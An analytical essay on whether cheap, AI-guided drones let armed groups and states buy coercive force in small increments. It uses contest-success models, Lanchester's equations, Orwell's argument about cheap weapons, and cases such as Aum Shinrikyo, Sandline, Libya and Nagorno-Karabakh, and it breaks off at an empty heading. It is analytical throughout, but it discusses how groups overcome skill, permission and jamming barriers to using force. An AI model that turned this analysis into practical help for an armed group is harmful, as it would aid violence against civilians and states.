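# Does AI make coercive power scale smoothly with money rather than in steps?

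## What it means for power to rise smoothly or in steps

Coercive power is the ability to make others obey by force or the threat of it. Governments hold most of it, through armies and police, but cartels, insurgencies and militias hold some too, and all of them have to pay for it. For most of modern history, armed force came in steps. An organisation either had trained infantry, an air force or a nuclear weapon, or it did not, and money alone was rarely enough to reach the next step. Cheap drones, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that guides some of them, may have changed this. One view is that each extra sum a group spends now buys a little more force. Other views are that the old steps remain, or that AI concentrates force in fewer hands.

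Suppose an armed group, meaning an organised force that is not part of a state, had $100,000, $10 million or $1 billion to spend in 1990.

The smallest sum, $100,000, bought rifles, explosives and the wages of a few men, but no aircraft. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that was arming itself in the early 1990s, reportedly paid Russian instructors $15,000 each for pilot training, so $100,000 would have hired six of them and left almost nothing for an aircraft. With $10 million, a group could hire specialists. In 1989 a Colombian drug gang hired 11 British mercenaries to kill Pablo Escobar, a leader of the Medellín cartel. The attempt ended when one of their two helicopters crashed while flying low over his estate, according to the television report on which the Los Angeles Times' *British Gunmen Reportedly Aimed to Kill Drug Lord* was based. Grey Dynamics' *Ex-SAS Mercenaries Versus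 Pablo Escobar* identifies the gang as the rival Cali cartel.

A billion dollars bought less coercive power than one might expect. José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, a trafficker who died a billionaire in 1989, reportedly financed death squads and fought both the state and the Cali cartel. In October of that year the government offered $581,000 for his capture, and by mid-December he was dead, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Aum is a better test, since it wanted the most powerful weapons that existed. Investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), put its assets at more than $1 billion. That was ten thousand times the smallest group's budget. Aum recruited scientists and made sarin, a nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It also bought one Soviet-made transport helicopter.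 Papers that police seized from its chief arms buyer contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, though the investigators could not tell whether anyone had discussed a sale.

Today force can be bought in small increments. Ukrainian operators have destroyed tanks with FPV drones, small drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, usually into the target. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) puts their price at about $500 each. At that price $100,000 buys 200 drones, $10 million buys 20,000 and $1 billion buys two million, not counting the cost of crews, radios or replacements. The number of drones therefore rises smoothly with money, but it doesn't measure how much obedience they can compel.

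### Obedience and destruction

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished "taking what you want" from "making someone give it to you". Taking uses brute force to overcome an opponent's strength, and it can achieve only what needs no help from the victim: killing, expelling, seizing, locking up. Making someone give depends on the power to hurt, which works through the victim's own choice. Unlike brute force, it works only if the threatener knows what the victim values and the victim knows what the threatener wants. The victim must also believe that refusal will bring pain and that compliance will prevent it.

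Schelling used the word "coercion" only for threats of this kind. In the wider sense, coercive power also includes brute force that produces obedience. Destruction alone does not count, and it has always been cheap. In a preface that the blog Isegoria transcribed in *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling remarked that a delinquent with a box of matches can burn in an hour a house that took several man-years to build. Aum hoped to emerge from mass killing as the supreme power in Japan. It was able to kill strangers on a train, but its members were arrested.

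An enemy can offset money spent on strength, because opposing strengths cancel. A country's tanks are worth less to it when its enemy has more. Pain does not cancel in this way, so a group far too weak to win a battle may still be able to hurt its enemy. Schelling's example is the Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough fear and frustration to influence Britain's decision. The same drone may therefore add to strength or to the power to hurt, depending on its target. A drone used against a trench adds to strength, and the defender's own drones can offset it. A drone used against a refinery far behind the front adds to the power to hurt, and the victim's ability to hit refineries in return may deter the attack but does not offset the damage.

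### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a minimum of money, skill, permission or loyalty below which extra spending buys almost no additional force. A failed contract illustrates most of these minimums. On 31 January 1997 the government of Papua New Guinea hired Sandline International, a private military company, to recapture copper mines on the island of Bougainville from separatists. The government agreed to pay $36 million in two instalments, according to the Papua New Guinea Commission of Inquiry's *initial report of the commission inquiry into transparency in government dealings*.

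The equipment included two Mi-24 assault helicopters, two Mi-17 troop carriers and 1,000 rockets, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal. A gunship has a fixed cost, since a buyer with a tenth of the money can't buy a tenth of one. A buyer who can just afford the gunship also gets little use from it without crew, fuel and spare parts. Spending therefore adds little power until it covers all of these, and then it adds a great deal.

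Buying weapons like these takes permission as well as money. The weapons never reached the client, even though it was a recognised government with a signed contract. Thai authorities held the cargo aircraft for about a week over discrepancies in its papers. Australia then had it diverted to an air force base in the Northern Territory and impounded the load. An armed group trying to buy the same helicopters would have needed even more people to consent or fail to notice.

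**Loyalty.** Papua New Guinea's own army arrested Sandline's contractors and deported them, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. A few years earlier, Angola's government had hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, for a fee reportedly above $40 million, and the company's men helped to take the rebel leader's headquarters at Huambo. According to The Independent, the government would probably have won anyway, but more slowly. Sandline drew most of its personnel from Executive Outcomes, so the two governments paid similar sums for largely the same pool of soldiers. Price therefore cannot explain why Angola's government got a military success and Papua New Guinea's got a mutiny. A good part of the difference comes from whether each country's own soldiers would accept the arrangement.

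**Skill and organisation.** Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and the Senate investigators thought it may have tried at least once to release a biological weapon in Tokyo, without success. Other groups that attempted biological attacks have had only limited success. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank quoted in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), attributes this to the "intrinsic complexity" of building and using such weapons. Past a certain point, groups lack people who can make a whole process work, and such people are hard to hire one at a time.

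A $500 drone lowers the fixed cost, but not necessarily the other minimums. A group may be able to afford ten thousand drones but train enough pilots for only three hundred.

### From money to capability, and from capability to outcome

The discussion so far has been about what economists would call a cost curve, the relation between what an actor spends and the armed capability it gets. A separate outcome curve relates the capability of each side to who wins, or to how much each side ends up with. Arguments about cheap weapons often treat the two curves as one. But capability can rise in a straight line with spending even if, at some threshold, a small increase in capability changes the outcome sharply.

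The standard tool for the second curve is a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize. The version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took over from the economist Gordon Tullock depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources:

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

C₁ and C₂ are the resources the two sides commit, and p₁ is the first side's chance of victory. If the prize can be divided, like territory or drug revenue, p₁ can instead be the first side's share of it. The mass effect parameter, m, sets how strongly a lead in resources becomes a lead in results. Equivalently, the odds, p₁/p₂, equal the resource ratio, C₁/C₂, raised to the power m.

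Suppose a side with 50 units of resources faces a rival with 100, a ratio of one half. With the two forces fixed, the weaker side's chance of winning depends on m, which measures how much the contest rewards being bigger. At m = 1, its odds are also one half, which makes its chance 0.33. At m = 0.5, the odds rise to about 0.71 and the chance to 0.41. At m = 3, the odds fall to one half cubed, or one eighth, and the chance to 0.11.

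Roughly, m measures how little luck affects the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which each side's performance in battle is its stock of weapons multiplied by a random error, and a higher m corresponds to less noise. They also show how to add a defender's advantage by weighting the two sides' terms. If the side with 50 is defending and would win two times in three against an equal force, then at m = 1 its chance of winning rises from 0.33 to 0.50, which cancels the attacker's two-to-one lead. At m = 3, the same advantage raises the defender's chance only to 0.20.

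The parameter m also determines where extra money helps most. If m is 1 or less, each added unit gains less than the one before it, which favors small groups with small budgets. If m is above 1, returns increase at first. At m = 3, against a rival with 100, each added unit gains more than the one before it until the weaker side reaches about 79, and a group that doubles from 5 to 10 gains very little.

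The extreme case is older than the formula. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked it out in 1914 in articles that became *Aircraft in Warfare*. He contrasted ancient battles, in which one man mostly fought one man, with modern ones, in which every rifle on one side can fire at anyone on the other. In a modern battle each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting:

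db/dt = −c·r and dr/dt = −k·b

Here b and r are the numbers of "Blue" and "Red" soldiers, and c and k measure how deadly each Red and each Blue soldier is. The equations imply that a force's fighting strength is the quality of its individual units multiplied by the square of their number. If 1,000 Blues fight 500 equally good Reds, all the Reds die and the Blues lose about 134. The surviving 866 Blues can then wipe out another 500 Reds, which brings total Blue losses to about 293. The two armies were the same size, but the Reds lost all their soldiers because they fought in two halves. Because strength depends on the square of numbers, a side outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to match its enemy.

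These equations include no luck, so the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer pointed out that as m goes to infinity, his own formula also becomes a pure step at the point where the forces are equal.

| Side 1's resources (rival has 100) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Lanchester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | stalemate |
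| 200 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |

The top row applies to an armed group facing a state with a hundred times its resources. The group's chance of winning ranges from about one in eleven to one in a million to zero, and the calculation does not include the price of drones. Sellers may offer force by the unit while a buyer's chance of winning still rises in steps.

Simulations of drone combat also suggest that power can rise in steps. In the model in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), one swarm of drones defends against another. Every function that governs losses is smooth, yet the defenders' weapons have a critical range. If they fall short of it, the effective size of the attacking swarm increases by a factor of 10 to 100. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), the mission is not feasible below a critical number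 of defenders. That number depends heavily on the modelling. In one type of engagement it is 21, about 52 or about 65, according to how losses affect the swarms' movement in the model. This is a reason to be cautious about any particular figure, but less so about the existence of a step.

*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* shows that data from historical air campaigns do not follow Lanchester's square law and instead have a marked asymmetry between attack and defence. So m is presumably finite. The size of m still matters a great deal, because the outcome of one war affects the next. Hirshleifer (2000) argued in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that the winner of one round has more to spend on the next, and that one side will probably come to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness (another name for m) is fairly low.

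### Refuges, submission and insurgency

The ratio formula has an odd implication. A side that spends nothing gets nothing, however little its opponent spends. Neither peace nor surrender can then be a stable outcome, because if both sides disarmed, either could take the whole prize with a single rifle. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a second form, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

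p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

The number k now has the same role as m. With k = 0.02, a side with 50 against 100 has a share of 0.27, and a side with nothing against 100 has a share of 0.12. With k = 0.04, those shares fall to 0.12 and about 0.02.

Hirshleifer argues that the ratio form suits something like an ideal battlefield, open and uniform, where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effect. The difference form, which lets an unarmed side keep something, suits wars in which the weaker side has sanctuaries, information is poor, and the victor grows tired or distracted. Most wars against insurgents and cartels look more like this. In the difference form, a side also gains the most from added strength when the forces are equal, which is roughly what the military historian Trevor Dupuy found in data on Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Hirshleifer's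 reasoning suggests that drones could hurt small groups if cheap aerial surveillance takes away their hiding places, because this would move a war towards the conditions of the ratio form, in which an unarmed side keeps nothing.

The difference form also has a defect. It treats a gap of 50 the same whether the armies number in the hundreds or the millions, so several theorists have proposed modified versions.

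Hirshleifer's contest does allow for surrender. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k at 0.04. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing but still keeps nearly 7 per cent of the prize. For cases between surrender and an even match, he could show only that both sides would act unpredictably. Ewerhart (2021) completed the analysis in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proving that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own), which takes one of four forms.

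In peace, neither side arms because the prize is worth too little to them. In submission, only one side arms. In insurgency, the stronger side keeps up a constant force, while the weaker side, at random, either does nothing or attacks with more force than the stronger side has committed. In war, both sides choose how much force to use at random.

Ewerhart then asked what moves a conflict from one form to another. If arms become cheaper for the weaker side alone, submission can turn into insurgency and then into war. His historical example is the North American fur trade, which made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century, and he mentions armed drones as a modern way to lower the cost of using force. As the price falls, the weaker side at first does nothing different. Then it begins to attack, very rarely at first, but its attacks are large from the start.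 A smooth fall in the price of weapons can therefore lead to years of quiet followed by a serious raid.

These models show which combinations of smoothness and steps are possible. Neither Hirshleifer nor Ewerhart estimates m or k for an actual war, so we cannot use the formulas to determine which combination we are in. The models also describe only contests of strength. Ewerhart assumes that negotiation is impossible or has already failed, which leaves out the bargaining that Schelling thought was the point of most violence. For example, a cartel that bombs a mayor's house to stop a police operation is using violence to bargain.

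### The drones themselves

The discussion below is mainly about two types of drone. The FPV drone is a short-range weapon, and in its basic form it needs a pilot and an unbroken radio link. The long-range attack drone flies hundreds of kilometres or more to its target and does not come back. It usually uses satellite navigation to follow a route its crew set before launch, so it needs no pilot in flight. It does need a launch crew, a list of targets and a supply of engines.

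The most common defence against both is jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite signals that a drone depends on. An FPV pilot whose link is jammed loses the picture, often in the last seconds before impact. One way around this is fibre-optic control, in which the drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable that carries the video and commands, so radio jamming cannot affect them. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

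Software is another answer. In terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and a program steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if the link to the pilot is lost. Other programs find and classify targets in video, navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when satellite signals fail, or coordinate several drones at once. None of this requires a large model. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that improves a cheap weapon's chance of a kill can have more strategic impact than a far more powerful general-purpose one, because it lowers the cost of damaging an enemy's most valuable equipment. Military planners also watch the cost exchange, which compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping it costs the defender.

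Most of these programs replace a pilot's skill or a radio link. Those that coordinate drones also reduce the number of operators a commander needs. If one operator can direct twenty drones, the commander depends on the loyalty of fewer people.

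## The case that force can now be bought by the unit

In the late twentieth century, very few armed forces could hit a chosen target from far away. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) gives three reasons. An attacker needed several technologies at once: a way to find the target, an aircraft or ship to carry the weapon, and a munition accurate enough to hit. Many of these were very expensive, and only a well-trained organisation could make them work together. A country that had bought two-thirds of such a system could do little with it, and the United States kept a near-monopoly for about two decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

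Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, argues that almost anyone can now acquire the basic means to strike accurately. He calls this "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) expect great powers, minor powers and armed groups all to have such weapons.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, has long argued that "small, smart, and many" can beat "few and exquisite". In *Power to the People*, a study of how terrorists adopt technology, Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) argues that ordinary people can now get means of violence that only states used to have. Delina Goxho goes furthest, concluding in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2026), a Brussels think tank, that drone warfare is open to any government,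 militia or rebel movement that can find a supplier and pay.

None of them presents this as a cost curve, but together their arguments imply one: accuracy no longer needs an expensive aircraft, the parts are sold commercially, software can replace scarce pilots, and there is no minimum order. If all of that is true, every increase in spending buys more force.

### How the thresholds are supposed to fall

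Much of the cost of military force used to come from accuracy. In the Second World War fewer than a fifth of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, and for decades the solution was an expensive aircraft with an expensive bomb. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) traces the change through the price of satellite navigation. The US Army's portable GPS receiver of 1980 cost as much, in today's money, as a median house in Mississippi, while a GPS chip now costs about as much as a toaster.

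Once guidance is that cheap, the vehicle carrying it can be cheap too. Hammes told the Institute for National Strategic Studies that Ukraine had employed carpenters to build wooden drones with outboard motors and a range of 750 kilometres. Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. These weapons are worse than cruise missiles, but they remove most of the fixed cost of long-range attack, because a group no longer has to buy an air force before it can hit a building in another city.

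Commercial parts are supposed to remove the need for government permission. Sandline's helicopters never reached Papua New Guinea because foreign governments had the chance to stop them, but drone parts such as small electric motors mostly travel as ordinary goods, which customs officers have little reason to inspect closely. Cronin, in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, calls this an open technological revolution, in which anyone can buy the technology and hobbyists help to improve it. Nuclear weapons and radar belonged to a closed one, in which officials could limit access because the technology was secret, expensive and hard to develop. Goxho cites a UN report that Islamic State West Africa Province, a jihadist group, has been importing spare parts commercially and assembling drones locally.

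Some of Goxho's other cases fit less well. The Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, have no air force and got their drones mainly through the United Arab Emirates, allegedly by way of Chad and Libya. Ukrainian specialists have trained rebels in northern Mali to use fibre-optic drones. Both groups needed a foreign patron, much as they would have in 1990. The monopoly in Goxho's title, *No Monopoly Left*, is the one Western states had over drone warfare, not the one governments claim over force. Many of the buyers she describes are governments. Turkey sells them drones without human rights conditions. In Ethiopia's Amhara region, more than 70 drone strikes have killed at least 669 people since 2023.

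Software such as terminal guidance is meant to deal with the shortage of skill, and it can run on modest hardware. According to *The LLM Mirage*, Ukraine's forces run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on compact computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a high-end data-centre chip. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, adds that terrorists can make do with worse software than armies can, because they care less about hitting the wrong people. He expects AI to do for them what it has done for programming, where people with no engineering background can now build things. (Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers and says openly that he has a commercial interest.)

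Cronin thinks, more broadly, that small groups can now mobilise fighters, reach distant targets and integrate complex systems, all of which used to take a national army.

This is the weakest part of the chain. Fishman himself, citing evidence from Ukraine and the Levant, describes autonomous force as "still a work in progress". Davis reports that most drones send what they see to a ground station for analysis, because their batteries cannot power much onboard computing. These drones still need a link to the station and someone to run it.

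Unlike a lone gunship, one drone with one operator is already a useful weapon. Davis calculates that the price of a single Javelin, the US Army's guided anti-tank missile, would pay for more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one in ten succeeded, that would be 13 hits. The comparison favors the drones because it leaves out the cost of operators, but it shows that a buyer can add force in small increments. Someone with half the price of a Javelin could still buy 65 drones.

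A group with more money can also buy larger weapons. Horowitz and Kahn place drones on a sliding scale from disposable to exquisite. An FPV drone costs hundreds of dollars, a long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands, and a reusable armed drone like those Turkey exports can cost millions. These prices are far apart, but a group that can't afford the next kind of drone can buy more of the cheaper kind.

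None of this directly removes the loyalty threshold. A commander may depend on fewer operators, but each could then do more damage by changing sides.

### Does each extra drone add force?

Even if a group can buy drones one at a time, whether each one adds force depends on the defence. Horowitz and Kahn say defenders can often shoot down up to 80 per cent of a long-range barrage. If a fifth of the drones always get through, force rises in proportion to spending, with 50 drones producing 10 hits and 100 producing 20.

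Suppose instead that the defender has 80 interceptors and each destroys one drone. Then 50 drones produce no hits, 100 produce 20 and 150 produce 70. An attack with 100 drones has the same result against either defence, so the success rate of one attack is weak evidence of whether force is rising smoothly or in a step.

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, found something like this step in missile combat between fleets. As Davis explains, a weaker fleet that fires first can destroy a stronger one if its salvo overwhelms the defences. But many of the people armed groups want to control have no interceptors. Against a village police post, the straight line is probably more accurate.

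Hammes's main example of a small force using such weapons is the Houthi movement in Yemen. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes 2025) quotes US figures showing that the Houthis targeted American warships more than 170 times and commercial vessels 145 times between October 2023 and March 2025. They had not hit a US warship, but they had sunk two merchant vessels and killed four mariners, and the United States had spent more than $1 billion protecting shipping. Hammes suggests one might say the Houthis won, since the United States called off its bombing campaign and the attacks continued.

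If the Houthis won, they did so through what Schelling called the power to hurt. They could not beat the US Navy in battle, but they could make the Red Sea expensive to use. Their campaign is weaker evidence about what money can buy, because they govern territory and use Iranian technology, some of which they now copy themselves. A cartel with the same budget might not find a supplier as willing as Iran.

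Hammes also believes that the new weapons favour the defender in battle, because attackers have to move, which gives away their position. If he is right, an armed group with drones will find it easier to keep the government out of a valley than to take the next one.

Choussat (2026) takes the argument to its extreme, warning that autonomous drones could give rogue states and terrorists a cheap way to kill very large numbers of civilians. Such an attack would give the attackers coercive power only if they could make people obey by threatening another one.

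### Orwell's rule

The idea that cheap weapons spread power long predates drones. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, but that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

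Orwell argued that the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it was effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance helped the state against the individual. Five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and by 1945 only three could. Orwell thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state.

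Cronin's research on dynamite gives the rule some support. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of her book, reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings she studied took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Supply seems to have mattered, although industrial regions probably had more anarchists as well as more factories. Even so, dynamite won its users little power. The revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881 did not bring down the monarchy, which lasted until 1917. European governments also reduced the bombings by regulating explosives. Orwell had allowed for this, writing that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

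An AI-guided drone passes the bicycle test on price, since an FPV drone costs about as much as a decent bicycle and copying the software costs almost nothing. It also has most of the qualities that Cronin found small groups look for in a weapon, such as being easy to carry and hide.

Drones do less well on simplicity. People can assemble a drone almost anywhere, but they rarely make the chips, motors and batteries themselves, and China dominates drone manufacturing. Orwell also praised the rifle for using little ammunition. A smuggled rifle can work for decades, whereas an attack drone is used up when it strikes, so a group that fights with drones has to keep buying them. The group can easily adjust its spending, but it remains dependent on its suppliers. It also has to replace the software as defenders find ways to defeat it.

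A musket was useless without someone willing to carry it, so cheap muskets favoured whichever side had the most willing people. If a few operators can direct many drones, cheap drones instead favour whoever can pay for them, who may not be on the side of the common people.

A single drone is therefore a simple weapon, like the rifle or the hand grenade. But a force of several thousand, with a steady supply of parts and regular software updates, looks more like one of Orwell's complex weapons, the kind that "makes the strong stronger".

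### What should follow if the view is right

If anyone can buy force by the unit, more armed groups should have strike weapons, including poor groups with no state behind them. If nearly every group with a serious drone force turned out to have a state backer, that would count against this view.

Sudden bursts of adoption would not count against this case, because a fall in prices could bring in many groups at once even if each group's own cost curve were smooth. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* compares terrorists' use of drones to punctuated equilibrium, an evolutionary pattern in which long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change. That comparison describes how drone use changes over time, not how a group's force grows with its spending.

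A harder test of whether force can be bought by the unit is to compare armed groups' budgets with the number of accurate strikes they can carry out in a month. Groups that can spend more should generally be able to carry out more strikes. If groups with similar budgets differed tenfold, something other than money would be determining the number. Horowitz would probably expect large differences. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, he said that the winners in periods like this tend to have "organizational capital", the ability to change how they fight, as well as wealth. Among armed groups, he credited only "sometimes sophisticated militant groups" with the ability to carry out precision strikes.

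If force can now be bought by the unit, warlords who acquire drones should need fewer followers to hold the same territory. If they keep paying as many gunmen as before, the drones have made them more destructive but no less dependent on their followers' loyalty.

If force can now be bought by the unit, we should also expect companies and rich individuals to begin acquiring modest amounts of it, enough to defend a mine or frighten a rival but far less than a state has. Many of them could afford it. If hardly any buy it, they may not want it, or they may fear prosecution. If fear of prosecution deters them, legal permission is still a threshold for acquiring force, however cheap drones become.

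## The case that skill, industry and organisation still set thresholds

A rich group might buy ten thousand drones and still be unable to do much with them. Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a version of this argument in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), years before FPV drones became common at the front in Ukraine. They argued that even if military drones became affordable, poor countries would still lack the infrastructure and organisation needed for advanced capabilities. If they are right, a fall in price does little to help a group reach the next threshold.

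### Making a drone and using one

Gilli and Gilli's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) separates the difficulty of making a drone from the difficulty of using it. Making an advanced drone takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries. Using one takes an organisation and supporting infrastructure. They tested both claims on surveillance drones, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

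Gilli and Gilli gave examples in The Diplomat. France spent about 15 years trying to imitate American and Israeli drones, failed each time, and in 2013 decided to buy the American Reaper. The Iraqi air force's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters. They compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains in the early twentieth century without asking how much railway it had.

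Their judgments about manufacturing have proved less accurate. They pointed out that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, an American design then 20 years old, and they were at least as doubtful about Iran. Within four years Turkish armed drones were striking targets in Libya, Syria and the Caucasus, and Russia later bombarded Ukraine with Iranian Shaheds. They also thought most countries, lacking communications satellites, could not operate drones much beyond 100 kilometres, but a long-range attack drone that follows a preset route does not need a satellite link.

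The industrial threshold also matters less to buyers of weapons than to makers. Azerbaijan won a war in 2020 with Turkish and Israeli drones. An armed group that can import drones, or assemble them from imported parts, does not need its own laboratories, but it still has to learn to use the drones.

Michael Horowitz, who coined "precise mass", had made a similar distinction in 2010. His adoption-capacity theory, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute summarises in its description of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that anyone adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how they recruit, train or operate. Those who can't afford an expensive innovation may look for a substitute, such as an ally who has it. Some organisations that can easily afford an innovation will still fail to adopt it if they have to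 remake themselves to use it.

Horowitz calls this capacity to change organizational capital, and a large, disciplined army may have little of it. He measured it in terrorist groups by their age, treating older groups as more rigid and so slower to adopt tactics such as suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli replied in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size was a better measure. Their disagreement points to a weakness in the whole view, because without an agreed measure, anyone can explain a group's failure with drones by deciding afterwards that it was badly organised.

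### Hiders and finders

Political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army fights matters more than what it owns. Shortly before the First World War, guns became so fast and accurate that troops who crossed open ground in the old way died. Armies had to learn to spread out, hide, use terrain as cover, and have some units fire while others moved. Biddle calls this the modern system and uses it to explain victory and defeat in land battles since then. It is hard to learn, but it sharply reduces the damage that even very advanced weapons can do. Biddle is also wary of claims of military revolutions. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats his list of inventions that people hailed too early, including dynamite, the machine gun and the atom bomb.

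Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They start with the sensors and guided missiles of the 1960s, which made flying combat missions far more dangerous. Israel lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. From then on, survival depended on staying hidden while finding the enemy, a contest the paper calls the hider-finder competition.

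Defenders find aircraft mainly by radar, but a radar reveals its position when it transmits. Crews have to limit their transmissions, move often and share what they see with other batteries. The attacker has a harder job, because the sky offers no cover and little concealment. Attackers have to locate the radars, trick hidden ones into switching on, jam those that survive and send the aircraft through the gap before it closes. Each task depends on the one before it. Removing the pilot changes none of this, and it adds a radio link that the defenders can attack.

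How much of this apparatus an attacker needs depends on the enemy's defences. Shoulder-fired missiles typically reach about 3.5 kilometres up and anti-aircraft guns about 6, so a drone that flies higher can attack a poorly armed enemy without jammers or decoys, although its crew still needs intelligence and communications. An attacker facing a network of radars and missiles that covers every altitude needs nearly all of the apparatus. The theory therefore implies that the threshold rises with the quality of the enemy's defences and may be very low against a village with none.

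### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara and colleagues tested the theory on three wars that other writers had described as drone revolutions. They reasoned that if drones helped the weaker side, that side should have relied on them more, especially when close to defeat. They compared each side's losses, who used drones and with what effect, and whether ground fighting had declined. Much of their evidence came from press reports and open-source assessments, so the figures are approximate.

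In western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli fought the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Haftar, backed by the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt, was stronger at first. Between May and July 2019, Turkey gave the government 12 Bayraktar TB2s, a type of reusable armed drone. Within a few months, Haftar's forces had used Russian-made short-range missiles to drive the drones almost entirely from the sky. In November, Turkey sent missile batteries, jammers and skilled operators. The jammers blinded Haftar's air defences, the missiles brought down his drones, and the government resumed its own strikes. The siege of Tripoli ended the following year.

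This is a threshold in the strict sense, because twelve drones did almost nothing for the government until the rest of the system arrived. But the government got that system from a patron within about six months instead of building it, and foreigners operated the drones on both sides.

Calcara and colleagues treat the government's loss of 22 of its 24 drones as evidence that drones had no offensive advantage. But by the counts they cite, it lost up to six in 2019 and 16 in the first half of 2020, when it was winning. The heavy losses may show only that someone was willing to keep replacing the drones.

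In Syria, rebel groups and Islamic State used small drones to scout and drop small bombs. Russian air defences disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Turkey's army did much better around Idlib in early 2020. Its specialists located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones and jammed Syrian radars, and its drones then struck the targets or passed the coordinates to artillery. Turkey suddenly lost its advantage when Syrian units stopped using phones and put their messages on paper.

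Calcara and colleagues also note that the Assad government, the Kurds and Islamic State each came close to collapse at some point, yet none of them turned to military drones to save itself. The government used more than 80,000 barrel bombs instead. They ask why everyone chose something else if drones were so cheap and effective. That was a fair question about the 2010s, but it is less telling now. According to early reports cited by Mandle (2025), a fellow at the US Army War College who is himself a sceptic, Ukrainian FPV operators and 150 drones helped the rebels who overthrew Assad in 2024.

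In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 Armenian air defence systems in the opening phase. Azerbaijan had converted old An-2 propeller planes to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, Azerbaijani forces attacked the radars. Armenia's missile batteries mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and its troops kept moving in the open in daylight for days after the danger was clear. Yet drones did little in the most important battle, for the town of Shusha, because fog kept them from attacking Armenian armour. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought their way into the town at close range.

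Azerbaijan and Armenia spent about the same on defence in 2000, $141 million and $152 million respectively. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Azerbaijan also had better tactics and Turkish backing in their 2020 war, so we cannot tell from the war which advantage mattered most, and people who believe that money buys military power could cite it as easily as those who doubt it.

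The levelling test as a whole has a similar problem. Calcara and colleagues found that drones widened the gap between strong and weak in all three wars, but the gap would also widen if anyone could buy force by the unit, because the richer side could buy more units. A purchase that achieves almost nothing by itself is better evidence for a threshold, and the clearest example in these wars is Libya's first 12 TB2s.

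### Small drones

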